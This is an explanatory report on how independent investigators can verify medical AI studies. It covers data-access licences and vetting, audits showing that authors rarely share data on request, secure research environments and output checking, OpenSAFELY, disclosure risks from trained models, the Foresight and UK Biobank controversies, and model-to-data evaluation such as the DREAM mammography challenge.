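1. The user logs in through a system that confirms her name, email address and institution.
2. She accepts a licence that bans re-identification, models that remember the data, and sharing outside her institution.
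3. She attests to the main requirements word by word, so that she makes a personal promise as well as binding her employer.
4. She describes what she plans to do, and the project posts this publicly with her full name.
5. The system marks each file with a hidden code unique to her, so that the project can trace a leak.

By April 2025, AI-READI had recorded 422 accesses. Its public set leaves out sex, race, medications and health records, among other things, and users may study only type 2 diabetes with it. The complete set requires a separate data use agreement. AI-READI leaves out sex and race to prevent findings that stigmatise a group, but as a result an investigator with only the public set can't check whether a model works equally well for women and men.

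| Design | Who may apply | Who decides | Permitted use | Stated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request (bladder-cancer study) | Anyone | Corresponding author | Set by the agreement | None |
| PhysioNet, credentialed | Anyone who passes both checks | PhysioNet staff | Lawful scientific research | 1–2 weeks |
| Human Dx | Employees of accredited academic institutions | Human Dx | Verifying one article | None |
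| Mount Sinai | People whose organisation will sign | Mount Sinai Innovation Partners | Non-commercial academic and educational | Up to a month, before the contract |
| AI-READI, public set | People with a recognised institutional login | Mostly automatic | Type 2 diabetes research | None, but described as rapid |

### What happens when people ask

Several teams have tested promises to share data by writing to the authors who made them. For *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) requested the data behind 1,792 articles published in 333 open-access journals in a single month. Nearly all the authors they contacted ignored the request or refused. The researchers concluded that authors who promise data are no more likely to supply them than authors who make no statement.

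In *Data sharing statements*, Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025) wrote to 419 clinical study authors who had offered data on request. They asked whether these authors were able and willing to share what was needed to replicate the main result, and when. Of those who replied, 31% said they were willing, which is 10% of everyone contacted. Another 49 authors agreed subject to conditions, most often legal or ethical ones. The paper's abstract says that the 31% "ultimately provided access", but the researchers did not ask anyone to send data.

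Privacy can't explain all of the unanswered requests. *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* (2025) reports that most of the systematic reviewers contacted did not answer either, though such reviewers mostly combine results from published studies and have no patient records to protect.

The closest test of what an investigator would face is *Evaluating the reproducibility and verifiability of nutrition research* (2026), which tried to verify 18 studies of potatoes and bowel cancer. Ten research groups did not reply. Two contacts had retired and declined to help, one group sent a file too incomplete to use, and a language barrier stopped one application. One group quoted a price of $51,644.73. Another was willing, but the ethics approval and contract would have taken more than eight months to get under way. The team could check the remaining two studies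 because one group sent everything and the other let the investigators travel to France and work on its computers.

| Audit | Contacted | Replied | Supplied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gabelica and colleagues | 1,792 | 254 (14%) | 122 (7%) |
| Archer and colleagues | 419 | 137 (33%) | Not requested; 43 (10%) were willing |
| *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions* | 118 | 27 (23%) | 22 (19%), some only in part |
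| *Evaluating the reproducibility and verifiability of nutrition research* | 18 | 8 (44%) | 2 (11%) in usable form |

These audits cover medicine in general, so the rate for AI studies could be different. The requests also differed, and a stranger running a survey may get fewer answers than someone with a specific doubt about a result. Even so, offers to share data on request are a poor basis for a system of checks.

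Journals have not solved the problem of data access by making authors state whether they will share their data. *Data Sharing and Reanalyses Among Randomized Clinical Trials Published in Surgical Journals* (2022) reports that researchers got the data for two of 65 trials from before such a policy and two of 65 from after it. Five of the later trials had offered data on request, but the researchers could not reach any of those five teams. Archer and colleagues suggest that some authors promise data because they fear that a refusal would count against their manuscript. Many may also be promising data that belong to a hospital or a sponsor.

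The Human Dx and Mount Sinai rules are better than a bare offer because they name an organisation that has to answer. But they are still promises, and both organisations could show they keep them by publishing how many people applied, how many got the data and how long it took.

### Waiting times

The time a holder quotes usually covers only part of the wait. Mount Sinai's month is for assessing the request, and lawyers for two institutions then have to agree on a contract. PhysioNet avoids this step by offering everyone the same ten clauses to sign or refuse. But during a backlog in April 2022, PhysioNet (2022) warned applicants of delays of up to 45 days. Systematic reviewers who supplied data took 37 days on average, and the slowest took 83.

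Government data can take much longer. Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor and AI researcher at Berkeley, told a committee of the US Congress that getting any federal health data takes "months or years", and that he needed ten years to assemble the data for his research on sudden cardiac death (Obermeyer 2025, *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*). He worked with colleagues in Sweden instead, where access was quicker despite European privacy rules. The ten years covers a whole research programme, so an investigator can't use it to estimate how long a single request would take. Obermeyer also co-founded a company that assembles health data for AI developers and would probably benefit from looser rules. His proposal that federal agencies publish their delivery times would still be useful, because outsiders now have little except anecdotes to go on.

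Delay does more harm to verification than to most new research. By the time an investigator has a contract, the developer may have replaced the model, as Google did with its breast-screening system. Hospitals may also have been using the old model for a year.

### Who picks and pays the investigator

These procedures test whether an applicant can be trusted with data, but none of the published rules covers whether she is independent of the study's authors. The Human Dx article lists the University of Oxford among its affiliations, yet Oxford employees appear to qualify to verify it under the rule as written. An academic who is developing a rival system and wants this one to fail also appears to qualify. A form on which applicants declare their ties to the developer and its competitors would be an easy way to address both conflicts of interest.

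Investigators in these schemes volunteer, which stops a developer from picking a friendly one but leaves a study unchecked if nobody comes forward. Researchers have little reason to volunteer, because the work is unpaid and universities tend to reward new findings more than confirmation of old ones. A developer could pay for the work, but an investigator who hopes for another commission has a reason to be lenient. A safer arrangement would be for the developer to pay a fixed fee to a journal or research funder, which would choose the investigator and pay her the same amount whatever she found.

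The organisation that grants access may have a stake in what investigators find. Human Dx supplied the cases for its study, and some of the authors work there. At Mount Sinai, requests go first to the authors and then to an office that also licenses the hospital's inventions. Neither fact shows that anyone would treat a critic unfairly, but a refusal would be more credible from someone without a stake, which is why some drug-trial schemes use independent panels.

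Even a study's lead researcher may lack the data needed to check it. Archer and colleagues note that in company-sponsored trials the sponsor often keeps the database and gives the lead researcher only the results of analyses chosen in advance. Most co-authors then rely on the first author's word that the data are sound.

### Terms that help and terms that defeat a check

A ban on sharing or re-identifying records hardly restricts an honest investigator and makes it easier for a hospital to agree. PhysioNet's rule on releasing code helps because others can then check the investigator's work. A verification-only rule like Human Dx's can also help, since a company that would never give its data to a competitor may accept a contract that forbids building anything from them.

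The phrase "verifying and reproducing" in such a rule clearly covers reproduction, but it may not cover reanalysis. In about a third of the Human Dx cases, the case's author listed more than one correct diagnosis, and Zöller and colleagues accepted a match with any of them. An investigator might want to leave those cases out and see whether doctors and models together still do best. A holder could read the rule as permitting or forbidding this, so the contract should say that investigators may use their own methods.

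Other reasonable terms can hinder some checks. An investigator who has promised not to identify anyone can't trace a suspicious record to a real patient, which is the main way to catch fabricated data. Someone at the hospital has to do this for her, and the contract should require the hospital to respond. PhysioNet does not let users publish individual MIMIC images or notes without the patient's explicit consent, so a critic who finds wrong labels can report how many there are but can't print an example. This matters less for a shared dataset than for a private one, because other approved users can look at the same records.

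Rules on destroying data can leave an investigator unable to defend her work. HealthShare Exchange's *Consent Waived Medical Records Research Use Case and DUA* (2024), which governs research on records pooled by health organisations around Philadelphia, requires users to certify that they have destroyed the data when they no longer need them. If a developer disputes a finding a year later, the investigator may have no data to re-examine. The data holder can solve this by keeping an unchanged copy and giving her access to it again.

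Some terms would make verification pointless. The worst is a requirement that the developer consent to publication, since the public would then see only the checks that went well. A confidentiality clause has the same effect if it covers the findings as well as the patient data. A developer can reasonably ask to review a draft for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, to point out factual errors and details that might identify patients, as long as it cannot block or rewrite the paper. The published Human Dx and Mount Sinai rules do not mention publication, so an investigator would have to secure the right to publish in the contract before opening any files.

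The right to end an agreement at any time is also risky. It does little harm at PhysioNet, which usually has no stake in what users find, but a developer with the same right could cut off an investigator as soon as the results looked bad. During a check, the agreement should end only if the contract is breached.

Holders can also forbid particular questions. HealthShare Exchange does not let health insurers use hospitals' data to analyse what those hospitals charge. Hospitals may have good commercial reasons for this, but a developer could use a similar clause to stop investigators from comparing its model with a rival's or testing it on a group of patients for whom it works badly.

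### Whether vetting keeps critics out

Vetting may favour people from established institutions and exclude those most likely to find fault. A retired statistician or a journalist with the right training does not qualify for Human Dx's data without an academic job, and the AI-READI login can't confirm the identity of people outside academia. According to APTOS's *Application for Credentialed Access*, the form for an eye-image collection, it helps to be a member of the society or to have a member as a reference. Informal sharing has a similar bias. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* (2026) found that 52% of requests to brain-imaging researchers received a reply, and that replies were less likely when the two sides had never met.

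Reviewing an applicant's purpose is also risky because the reviewer may dislike the question. Obermeyer warns that layers of federal approval allow ideological bias, and argues that government should not decide which questions researchers ask. The same concern applies to a hospital deciding whether to help someone who suspects its own study is wrong. PhysioNet asks only for a general purpose, which gives reviewers less opportunity to judge an applicant's question.

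The custodians answer that their first duty is to patients. Hallaj and colleagues acknowledge that controlled access can exclude people without a trusted institution, but say that vetting reduces misuse. They present the academic-only login as a limitation of the identity system and are looking for other ways to verify people. Archer and colleagues report a further worry that people who don't know a field will misread its data and publish false alarms.

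The strongest argument for requiring investigators to give their names and have an academic employer is that the hospital can hold them to account. It can't enforce a contract against someone whose name it doesn't know, and an employer gives it somebody else to complain to. This matters most when users download a copy of the data, as they do from PhysioNet, and less when the data stay on the hospital's own computers. The argument that other investigators would raise false alarms is weaker, because academic employment doesn't guarantee competence and the original authors can publish a reply to a bad critique. A data holder could instead ask any applicant for evidence of relevant skills, such as earlier analyses of similar data.

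AI-READI posts data users' names and plans, which lets participants see who is using their data and why. Hallaj and colleagues accept that this could deter some users, and it might well deter a junior researcher who plans to challenge a powerful group. For verification requests, a data holder could delay the posting until the work is finished.

Holders could also publish their refusals with reasons, and outsiders could test whether holders favour some applicants over others. *Causal evidence of racial and institutional biases in accessing paywalled articles* (2025) describes a suitable method. Researchers emailed authors who had offered data on request and varied the sender's apparent race, country, institutional rank and stated purpose. A funder could test a hospital in a similar way by sending it pairs of applications that differ only in whether they propose a new study or a check on an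 old one.

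## Working inside a secure research environment

Investigators used to download the data once they were approved. Many data holders now keep the records on their own computers and let the investigator log in to a secure research environment, a monitored system where approved users can analyse sensitive data but can't take it away. British health bodies also call this a trusted research environment or a secure data environment, and European Union rules will require something like it for much of the research done on health records. This protects patients better than a contract alone, but the investigator has to rebuild somebody else's AI study on a third party's computers, under rules written mainly for people who make statistical tables.

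### The Five Safes

In the early 2000s, statisticians at Britain's Office for National Statistics began grouping the safeguards around confidential data under five headings, now known as the Five Safes. The operators of most British secure research environments say they follow this framework.

| Heading | What the data holder asks | What it means for someone checking an AI study |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Can we trust this user? | She goes through vetting, training and a contract |
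| Safe projects | Is this a lawful and worthwhile use? | Checking an old result has to count as one |
| Safe settings | Can anyone get in, or take data out, without permission? | Her code has to run on the holder's computers |
| Safe data | How much could the records reveal? | The holder removes names and may remove details she needs |
| Safe outputs | Could the results identify a patient? | Staff review her results before she can publish them |

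A data holder can relax one safeguard if it tightens another. A hospital that strips nearly every detail from its records can be less strict about who uses them, while one that offers full clinical notes has to be strict about everything else. Two environments can therefore both follow the Five Safes and still give an investigator very different data.

Calling a research environment secure does not guarantee that staff check the files leaving it. *GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models*, from DARE UK, a publicly funded programme that develops these environments, explains that people trust them because no file leaves until staff have checked it. UK Biobank said it followed the Five Safes, a framework that includes "safe outputs". But *The Adolescent Health Study*, from medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of medical records, quotes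 UK Biobank's description of safe outputs as "we review researchers' publications". Nobody reviewed the files that users took off its platform, and the consequences became public in April 2026.

### One reproduction, step by step

Suppose a hospital has published a study of software that finds lung cancer on CT scans, and an investigator has permission to rerun the test on scans from the same 2,000 patients. She has the authors' code and the trained model. The scans are in the hospital's secure research environment.

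The investigator first has to get the code into the environment. Staff usually scan incoming files for malicious software and check that she isn't bringing in other data that would help identify patients. They can read a short statistics script, but nobody can read a trained model, which is a large file of numbers. Some common model formats can also run commands when a user opens the file. A cautious hospital may therefore refuse the model. The authors can make approval easier by saving it in a format that holds only numbers.

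Next she rebuilds the software. An AI study may depend on specific versions of dozens of packages, along with a driver for the graphics processors (GPUs) that run neural networks. Most environments have no open internet connection and offer packages from an approved list, which may not include a three-year-old version or a tool that one laboratory wrote. Many AI scripts also try to download a ready-made neural network the first time they run, and stop when they can't. If the investigator substitutes newer packages and gets a different result, she won't know whether the study or the substitution caused the difference. A container, which Google's critics had suggested in 2020, avoids most of these problems by bundling the original versions, provided the hospital accepts containers from outside.

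The environment also needs enough computing power to run the analysis. Environments designed for tabular data may have no GPUs, and NHS England's national environment had no multi-GPU cluster until researchers on an AI project called Foresight set one up. This matters less if the check only runs a finished model on the test set, which takes much less computing than training it again. If each scan takes five minutes on ordinary processors, 2,000 scans take about a week, which is slow but possible. Retraining the same network without GPUs could take months, so a check that includes training may not be possible.

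A chest CT with 300 slices takes up about 150 megabytes, so a test set of 2,000 scans fills about 300 gigabytes, and preparing the images for the model can easily create a second copy twice that size. A virtual desktop meant for spreadsheets may not have the space. The hospital may also have altered the images to protect patients. Software can reconstruct a face from a head scan, so data holders often remove the face before giving anyone access. If the authors tested their model on the unaltered scans, the investigator is not repeating their analysis exactly.

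Even with the right files, different GPUs can round numbers slightly differently, so a patient whose score is very near the threshold may switch from positive to negative. The investigator should decide before the run how large a difference she will accept, because afterwards she may be tempted to choose a limit that suits the result.

Finally, staff decide which results can leave the environment. In this output checking, they mostly look for small groups and for figures that reveal a small group when subtracted from each other. If the model missed 31 cancers overall and 30 in patients under 80, it missed one in a patient aged 80 or over, and a neighbour might know who that is. Environments commonly suppress small counts and round the rest.

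Rounding can make a successful reproduction look like a failure. When counts are rounded to the nearest five, the rotator-cuff study's 217 correct answers out of 258 become 215 out of 260, and its accuracy falls from 84.1% to 82.7%. If the investigator's exact figure matches the published one, the checkers could safely release it because it is already public. If she gets 216 instead, releasing that figure would show that the two runs differ by one patient, so she may have to report only that the difference was smaller than five.

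Some standard AI results also need more care than researchers might expect. On a small test set, each step in a receiver operating characteristic curve can correspond to one patient, so the exact curve shows the order in which the model ranked people with and without cancer. A checker might ask for a smoothed curve or only the area under the curve. The checker is unlikely to release example scans or the file of case-by-case predictions and labels, in which every row describes a patient. The investigator can use that file inside the environment, but her readers have to trust her account of what it contained unless the hospital lets someone else examine it.

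### What it costs

UK Biobank publishes its prices, so investigators can estimate the cost of a check. Its fee list covers access, and its cost calculator covers the cloud platform.

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Three years' access to questionnaires, physical measurements and linked health records | £3,000 |
| The same, plus blood tests and genotypes | £6,000 |
| The same, plus imaging and whole genomes | £9,000, with imaging temporarily in the £6,000 tier |
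| Three years' access for students and people in lower-income countries | £500 |
| A machine with 72 processors and no GPU | £2.26 an hour, or £0.60 if interruptible |
| The cheapest machine in its current range with eight GPUs | £11.29 an hour |
| Storing the user's own files | About 2p per gigabyte a month |
| Taking files off the platform | About 5p per gigabyte |

Access fees exclude VAT, and each additional institution costs £1,000. New users receive £40 of computing credit, and new projects could get a further £1,000 until the summer of 2026. According to UK Biobank, around 90% of projects on the platform spend less than £1,000 on computing. One researcher spent under £5, and another about £14,000 processing genome data for everyone in the study.

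Researchers who use the platform for AI are less happy with it. For *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them*, Karpurapu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks there on pulse recordings from 170,624 people, to test Apple's claim that a watch can estimate its wearer's age. They complain of long waits for access, high costs and the need to manage resources carefully so that the platform doesn't terminate a job. They give the price of 48 hours on the 72-processor machine as £94. At the calculator's prices, the same time costs about £109, or £29 on an interruptible machine, which the cloud company can take back mid-run.

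Computing seldom appears to be the main expense. The Foresight team trained its national model on eight GPUs in four days, which would cost about £1,100 at UK Biobank's rate, although the chips may differ. An investigator checking one study based on UK Biobank's scans pays several times as much for three years of access, even if she needs only a month. UK Biobank could help by selling short, cheap access for verification. Her own time will probably cost more than either the computing or the access, especially if she spends weeks looking for missing packages.

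### What OpenSAFELY offers a verifier

In an ordinary secure environment, the investigator logs in, opens the records and works on them much as she would on her own computer. OpenSAFELY doesn't let researchers browse patients' records. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine set it up in 2020, with the companies that store most English GP records, to study Covid-19. A researcher writes her analysis on her own computer and tests it on invented patients whose records have the same layout as the real ones. She then sends the code to the platform, which runs it where the GP records are already stored. She sees summary results and error messages, and staff review the results before release. The platform keeps a public log of the runs, and researchers must publish their code when they publish their findings.

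Unstated selection rules often kept Johnson and colleagues from rebuilding groups of intensive-care patients. On OpenSAFELY, the public code must contain the selection rules because only the code selects the patients. Anyone can read the code without applying for access, and can run it on invented patients to see what it does.

OpenSAFELY's log is more unusual. An investigator who gets a study's code from its authors has to trust that it is the version they used, and she rarely learns which analyses they abandoned. With the log, she can match the published result to a specific run and version of the code. If the authors ran twelve versions of a model and reported one, she can see the other eleven. She still has to judge whether they were choosing the most flattering result or fixing mistakes, since the log looks much the same either way. Other environments also record their users' activity,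 mainly for security, and could give a verifier the relevant records.

Some checks are harder on OpenSAFELY because investigators can't open patient records. They can't compare a diagnosis code with the doctor's notes or notice that a batch of patients looks invented, so they can only write code that counts suspicious patterns. GP records also change as practices correct and add to them, so investigators still need a frozen copy of the data. They need approval before running any code on real patient data.

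OpenSAFELY was also designed for statistics on coded GP records. It suits a model that predicts strokes from diagnoses and prescriptions, but a lung-cancer model needs scans, which the platform doesn't hold. A hospital could use the same design for its own image archive, with public code and logs and invented scans for practice, though realistic scans are harder to invent than table rows. Doctors may also find the design easier to accept. The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union that helped to halt Foresight, praises the platform's pandemic work in *AI, private platforms, and the risk to NHS data sovereignty*.

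### Why a trained model is harder to release than a table

A results table has perhaps fifty numbers, and a checker can check how many patients each one describes. This doesn't work for the national Foresight model, because none of its 243 million parameters describes anything by itself. Together, however, the parameters may retain information about particular patients.

A trained model can retain information about individual patients. A nearest-neighbour model makes a prediction by looking up the most similar patients in its training data, so it has to store their records. A decision tree may have a branch that only one patient reached. Neural networks don't keep a list of patients, but they can still memorise unusual cases. Given the beginning of a rare medical history, a model trained to continue such histories might reproduce what actually happened to that patient.

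A subtler risk is that someone could use a model's higher confidence on its training cases to work out whether a particular person was among them. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with HIV, for example, anyone who found out that a colleague was in the training data would know that the colleague has HIV.

Before releasing a model, staff of the secure environment can attack it to measure how much it reveals about who was in the training data. A tester takes 1,000 patients from the training data and 1,000 who were not in it, and uses only the model's answers to try to tell the two groups apart. An accuracy near 50%, close to what guessing would achieve, can still hide leaks about a few patients. Suppose she can identify ten of the training patients with certainty and has to guess about everyone else. She will be right about 1,005 times in 2,000, or 50.25%, even though the model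 has exposed ten people. A good test therefore also measures how many training patients the tester can identify with almost no false alarms.

Output checkers had little guidance when researchers first asked to take trained models out of secure environments. Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues found in *Machine learning models disclosure from trusted research environments (TRE), challenges and opportunities* that the existing guidelines for statistical results did not satisfactorily cover these models. Several of the same people then worked on GRAIMATTER, a publicly funded British project that ran for most of 2022. Jefferson, Liley and colleagues concluded in *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (2022) that the environments had no mature processes for handling disclosure risk from trained models, and that it was unreasonable to expect every environment to understand that risk. They published draft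 recommendations and expected to revise them. According to GRAIMATTER's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), the project also developed methods and tools for testing models, and members of the public helped shape its advice.

A follow-up project, SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs), turned some of this into free software. One part works alongside the programs researchers already use to make tables. It checks each table against the environment's rules as researchers produce it and flags any that break them, so staff can concentrate on the doubtful cases. Another part runs simulated attacks on trained models and reports how well the attacks worked. People still decide what to release, and the tests can only show that the attacks tried did not work.

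Few environments have staff who can interpret such a report. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* calls checking models for disclosure "very much a specialist activity", and asks only that managers understand the risks well enough to make sensible decisions. The University of Dundee's *GRAIMATTER Guidelines and Resources for AI Model Access* lists newer guidance, including a practical guide and a framework called RELEASE-AI, both presented in autumn 2025. In November 2026, researchers were still developing tests for memorised records in large models of patients' histories, the subject of *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026).

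A dishonest user could also smuggle out records by hiding them among a model's millions of numbers, where no checker would see them. Retraining the model with differential privacy would reduce what it reveals, but would produce a different model from the one in the paper, with different accuracy.

For verification, it is often better to keep the model inside the secure environment. An investigator who can run it there can measure its accuracy and take out a small table of results, which staff know how to check. The model needs to leave only if she wants to test it on patients whose data are held elsewhere, and even then it may be possible to send it directly to another secure site instead of to her.

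### The Foresight case

The public may learn little about a model that stays inside a secure environment, as is the case with Foresight. It works like the language models behind chatbots, but it reads a patient's diagnoses, procedures and other coded events in order and predicts what comes next. An early version was trained on data from 1.5 million patients at King's College Hospital in London. *Foresight* (Ellershaw, 2025), a presentation by one of the researchers, describes the national version, trained on about 8 billion events from the de-identified records of 57 million people in England. The model and its predictions stay in NHS England's environment, and the companies that supplied the computing have no access to either.

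The researchers announced the Foresight AI project on 7 May 2025. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) reported that the model was still "being trained" and quoted Richard Dobson, one of the project's leaders, as saying that using it nationally would "potentially demonstrate more powerful predictions". The British Heart Foundation's article of the same title reported the researchers' view that the model could transform patient care. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* went further, calling it a "groundbreaking AI initiative".

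GPs objected within weeks, because their patients' records were in the environment for Covid-19 research only. On 29 May, a joint committee of the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) advised NHS England to pause the project and refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator. In an RCGP statement (2025), the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". NHS England then paused the work, as Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reported.

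The researchers argued that the project was Covid research. In the slides, Ellershaw repeatedly notes the restriction to Covid research and describes a plan to predict the direct and indirect effects of the pandemic by estimating people's risk of some 1,500 diseases. The researchers planned to test accuracy by age, sex and ethnicity, and to compare Foresight with logistic regression. The design was sensible, and the comparison would have shown whether the large model was worth the extra effort. But with 1,500 diseases on the list, GPs understandably thought the Covid purpose had become rather broad.

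In August 2026, researchers from the project published a preprint. In a passage quoted by medConfidential, they explain that before the pause they had trained several versions of their model, generated predictions and calculated overall performance figures, but had not yet asked to export those figures through NHS England's output check. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that the project had claimed success without evidence. It says the researchers must produce checked results, admit that the press release was based on nothing, or admit that they broke the Five Safes.

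The passage supports part of this. If nobody had requested the figures, then when Foresight's backers were praising it in May 2025, no outsider could have seen approved evidence that it worked. But the King's College announcement mostly described hopes, which don't require results, so medConfidential's three options are not the only ones. The charge fits NHS England better. medConfidential quotes its case study as saying that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits for healthcare delivery", and no published result demonstrates them. Saying that there is no evidence of success also goes too far, because NHS England's computers may hold evidence, good or bad, that nobody outside can see.

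The groups involved also disagree about who was in charge. According to medConfidential, Health Data Research UK, the national institute whose data centre coordinated access, told the ICO that NHS England had made the decisions. The ICO accepted this, which ended the complaint against the institute. medConfidential argues that the preprint contradicts the institute's account, because it tells would-be users to write to the institute first and credits one of its leaders with coordinating approvals. These details show that the institute had a real role in deciding who got access, but they don't settle who was legally responsible, since an organisation can handle applications for someone else.

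An independent investigator would struggle to resolve any of this. According to Ellershaw's slides, the model is tied to the project's own data-sharing agreement, so the investigator would need NHS England to add her to that agreement or write a new one, and her check would have to count as Covid research. The pause also stops the original researchers from exporting their figures. NHS England could put the existing figures through its normal output check, which would need no new analysis of patients' records. It may hesitate if it thinks the training went beyond what the data were for, because publishing the results could look like approval. If it withholds them, it could still publicly explain why.

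medConfidential's own proposal would help a verifier. It wants researchers to do all their testing inside the environment and to export what they have learned rather than the model. Its reason is privacy, but a hospital that followed this advice would have to keep the model in working order next to the data, which is what an investigator needs.

### The security record

The best-documented failure of controlled access so far happened at UK Biobank. When it opened to researchers in 2012, approved users downloaded the data and promised to delete them afterwards. UK Biobank introduced a cloud platform in 2020 and required nearly all users to work on it from mid-2024. Users could still export their results, and nobody checked that the exported files contained only results.

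In April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that someone was offering its participants' records on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity found two more listings. All three came from approved projects at Chinese hospitals, according to its Oversight Committee's report (UK Biobank, 2026). In one case, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login. In another, a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. The committee acknowledges that it had limited opportunity to independently verify what happened.

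The UK Biobank records listed for sale carried no names, but a government minister told Parliament that at least one dataset covered all 500,000 volunteers, according to Civil Society's *Research charity refers itself to ICO* (2026). Accounts of what the records contained differ. The Next Web's *UK Biobank's 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* lists genome sequences among the contents, whereas the committee later described only tables. medConfidential puts the full set of tables at about 20 gigabytes, which would cost about £1 to take out at the platform's current charge.

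UK Biobank's vetting and contracts did not prevent this, because at least two of the people involved had not been vetted and the contracts allowed punishment only afterwards. UK Biobank banned the researchers and institutions and closed the platform to everyone. It told volunteers in *A message to our participants* that it planned to limit the size of files users could take away. A size limit would stop someone from taking everything at once, but a yes-or-no diagnosis for all 500,000 people fits into half a megabyte. The committee went further and said the platform would stay closed until there was an output check. Staff would check outputs by hand at first, and an automated system would follow in early 2027.

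The committee expects this to make a repeat impossible. That seems too confident, because UK Biobank believes that the people responsible altered the data before exporting them, and a checker can miss a disguised file. But getting records past a reviewer is much harder than downloading them freely, and the attempt leaves evidence. An output check also can't remove the copies that researchers downloaded before 2024. The Next Web reported that an investigation in March 2026 had found UK Biobank data leaked dozens of times through GitHub, where researchers publish code. Anyone who uploads a whole project folder there without checking it may publish patient data along with the code. The committee wants researchers to delete old copies and UK Biobank to audit whether they have.

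Data holders can also break their promises without any lapse in security. Scotland's government asked more than 130,000 schoolchildren about topics such as bullying and sexual experiences, on a form that said the local authority would not tell anyone their answers. According to medConfidential, which quotes BBC reports, a charity set up by the government later advertised the data to outside researchers, and the government deleted the data after an outcry. A secure environment could have prevented leaks, but letting outside researchers see the answers would still have broken the promise to the children.

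Breaches also delay investigators who follow the rules. Karpurapu and colleagues published their test of Apple's claim on 17 April 2026, within days of UK Biobank suspending access. Anyone who then wanted to rerun their analysis on the same recordings had to wait for the platform to reopen.

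## Running the AI model where the data are held

Model-to-data evaluation can test a model without investigators working inside the data holder's system. The developer sends the finished model to the organisation that holds the records, which runs it and returns only the scores. The method is suitable when a hospital can't release its records and the developer won't release its software.

### How a test works

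A research team in London used this method to compare commercial software for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. The images came from a screening programme at the Homerton hospital trust. Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues (2024), in *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images*, describe the procedure, which comes down to five steps:

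1. The company signs an agreement and receives a practice set of 6,268 images from 1,000 old screening visits. It doesn't get the human graders' verdicts, and none of these patients are in the real test.
2. The company packs its software into a container that reads a list of images and writes a list of answers.
3. The researchers run the container on the practice images in the hospital's secure research environment, while the company runs the same images on its own computers. If the answers differ, the company fixes the software and tries again.
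4. Once the answers match, the researchers run the software on the hidden images, which the company never sees.
5. The researchers match the software's answers to the human grades, which they keep in a separate place, and calculate the scores.

Once the software's output matches the practice answers, the company can't later blame a bad score on a faulty installation. The software also had to run without an internet connection, to comply with NHS rules on data. A program that can go online, or write arbitrary data to a file, could leak patients' records along with its answers.

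Preparation usually took longer than the test. Companies needed between 48 and 269 days to package their software, and fixing problems found with the practice images took another 8 to 218 days. Several products normally run in the company's cloud and had trouble working offline. The fastest system processed the hidden images in 13.5 hours. The slowest would have needed 105 days, but the researchers ran several copies at once and finished in 15 days.

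### What each side protects, and what the investigator can't see

The hospital keeps its records, and its output checkers only have to approve a short table of percentages. The developer doesn't have to share its training code or publish the model. But the hospital receives a copy of the software, so Fajtl and colleagues signed a confidentiality agreement with any company that asked for one.

This arrangement could have overcome Google's objection that it did not own the American mammograms. The hospital system that owned them could have run a packaged copy of Google's model on the same images, and an outside investigator could have compared the scores with the published ones.

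More often, the hidden cases come from patients who were not in the original study, so the test is an external validation. That makes data leakage much less likely, because a developer can't train on images it has never had. Someone still has to confirm that the developer never had them, since companies buy records from many hospitals. Fajtl and colleagues state that no company had used images from this screening centre to develop its software.

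In return, the investigator may have to accept a score without seeing the cases behind it. If a model misses 30 cancers, she can't look at the scans to find out what they have in common. She also can't tell whether the hospital left out blurred images, or whether some apparent errors are due to wrong labels.

How much an investigator loses depends on how closely she works with the hospital. The London researchers belonged to none of the companies and worked with the hospital, so they could link each answer to the patient's grade, age, sex and ethnicity. An investigator who receives only a sensitivity and a specificity by email has to trust whoever ran the test. The hospital could help her by also reporting scores for each group of patients, stating how many cases it excluded and why, and having a second doctor relabel a random sample.

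### The DREAM mammography challenge

An early large test of this kind finished more than two years before Google published its breast-screening study. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes an open competition that ran from late 2016 to late 2017 as part of DREAM, a series of public contests on biomedical problems. The organisers had 144,231 screening examinations of 85,580 women from Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health system. About 1.1% of the women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

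The organisations that supplied the mammograms did not allow competitors to download or view them. Teams submitted their models in software containers, and cloud computers behind a firewall trained and tested them. The organisers used half the American data for training and 20% for a public leaderboard, and held back the remaining 30% for the final ranking. They also had 166,578 examinations of 68,008 Swedish women from the Karolinska Institute, which they used only for testing.

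Of the 126 teams that took part, 31 submitted a model for the final ranking. To compare the models with radiologists, the organisers set each model's threshold so that the model caught the same share of cancers as the radiologists had, then compared specificity.

| Who reads the mammogram | Specificity, US women (sensitivity 85.9%) | Specificity, Swedish women (sensitivity 77.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 66.3% | 88.0% |
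| Eight leading models combined | 76.1% | 92.5% |
| One radiologist | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| Eight models plus one radiologist | 92.0% | 98.5% |

The best model would have recalled 337 of every 1,000 healthy American women for more tests, compared with 95 for the radiologists. The DREAM result is easier to trust than Google's later claim to have beaten radiologists, because no DREAM team could choose which cases to count or which measure to report. It doesn't refute Google's claim, though, because DREAM tested older software on different women.

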